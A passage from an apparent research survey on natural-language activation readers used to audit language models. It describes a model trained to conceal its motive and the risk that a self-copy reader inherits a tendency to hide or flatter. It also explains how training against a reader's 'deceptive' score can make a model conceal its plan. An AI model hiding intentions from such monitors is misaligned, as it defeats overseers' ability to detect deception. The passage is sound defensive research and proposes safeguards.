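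Even an accurate description covers only what an activation contains at one point in the model's computation. Researchers can't currently use NLAs to explain how the model combines information across layers or what algorithm it uses, and a larger reader of the same kind would have the same limitation. The proposal to train readers on the results of experiments is partly a response to this. A reader that could predict which earlier tokens had shaped a representation would reveal more about the computation, but researchers would have to check its predictions against real experiments.

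### Faults that the reader inherits

A reader made from a copy of the subject model inherits its mistakes along with its knowledge. For example, a reader made from Gemma 3 27B might correctly report that the model expects `randomNum(10, 2)` to return numbers from 2 to 9 without detecting the error. If the copy also tends to flatter or to hide something, this could affect what it writes about the original.

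The best evidence against this worry comes from the audit of the Haiku model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from a copy of the model that had learned to conceal its motive, and the NLA's descriptions still revealed the motive. After the copy was trained to describe activations, any remaining tendency to conceal the motive was apparently too weak to keep it hidden.

However, that model had only learned to conceal its motive in conversation with users. It hadn't been trained to mislead someone who reads its activations, and it wasn't capable enough for this to be a demanding test. A more capable model might recognise that it was producing reports about itself and pursue the same goal in its new role. Reconstruction training would discourage false reports only to the extent that they made reconstruction worse, and individual false claims often don't.

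An outside reader avoids much of this risk, and the results with the 4B Qwen reader suggest that it needn't be as large as the subject model. It may be best to use both a copy and an outside reader, because a copy is more likely to know the subject model's concepts, while a reader from a different family is less likely to share its faults. If the two disagree about an important statement, the auditor knows to examine it more closely. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both learned the same misconceptions from similar web text.

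### Training a model against its reader

Suppose a reader reports that a model is planning to deceive its users. The developers might be tempted to penalise such reports during training. If $\theta$ stands for the subject model's weights and $\phi$ for the fixed weights of the reader, they would minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, P_\phi\big(\text{“deceptive”} \mid h(\theta)\big)$$

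The second term falls if the model stops planning to deceive, or if the plan remains but the activation $h$ changes so that the reader no longer detects it. The loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and the reader would report no deception in either case.

Pan and colleagues' steering method already applies this pressure directly, because it follows the reader's gradient towards a chosen answer whether or not the subject model's behaviour changes.

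Training against a reader can still work as intended, at least briefly. When Chen and colleagues trained a model away from harmful SelfIE descriptions, it gave far fewer harmful answers under attack. They measured success by the answers, not the descriptions, so the model couldn't have passed merely by becoming harder to read. But they made only eight updates, and thousands of updates against the same reader would create much more opportunity for changes that make its descriptions wrong.

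Developers can apply a weaker form of the same pressure without meaning to. If they train several versions of a model and release the one with the least worrying descriptions, they may select the version that is hardest to read. Each round has a small effect compared with training on the descriptions directly, but the effects could add up over many rounds.

The simplest protection is to use readers for testing and keep them out of the reward. Developers can also keep one reader out of all training decisions and compare its reports with those of the reader they use every day. After major changes to the model, they can train a new reader from scratch. If the plan is still in the activations in a different form, the new reader may learn to read that form, which the old one never learned. Developers can also plant a known secret before training and check whether readers still find it afterwards,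 which would show how much the training had reduced the readers' sensitivity.

Training can also make a model easier to read, and Dingeto's method, RECAP, does this for chosen facts. An NLA trained on a RECAP version of Pythia-160M stated words correctly 44% of the time (95% confidence interval 39% to 51%), compared with 6% (4% to 9%) for one trained the same way on an ordinary version. The result was stable across three versions of the subject model trained with different random seeds. The reader had the same size and training in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from changing the subject model. But researchers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't yet make unfamiliar concepts readable.
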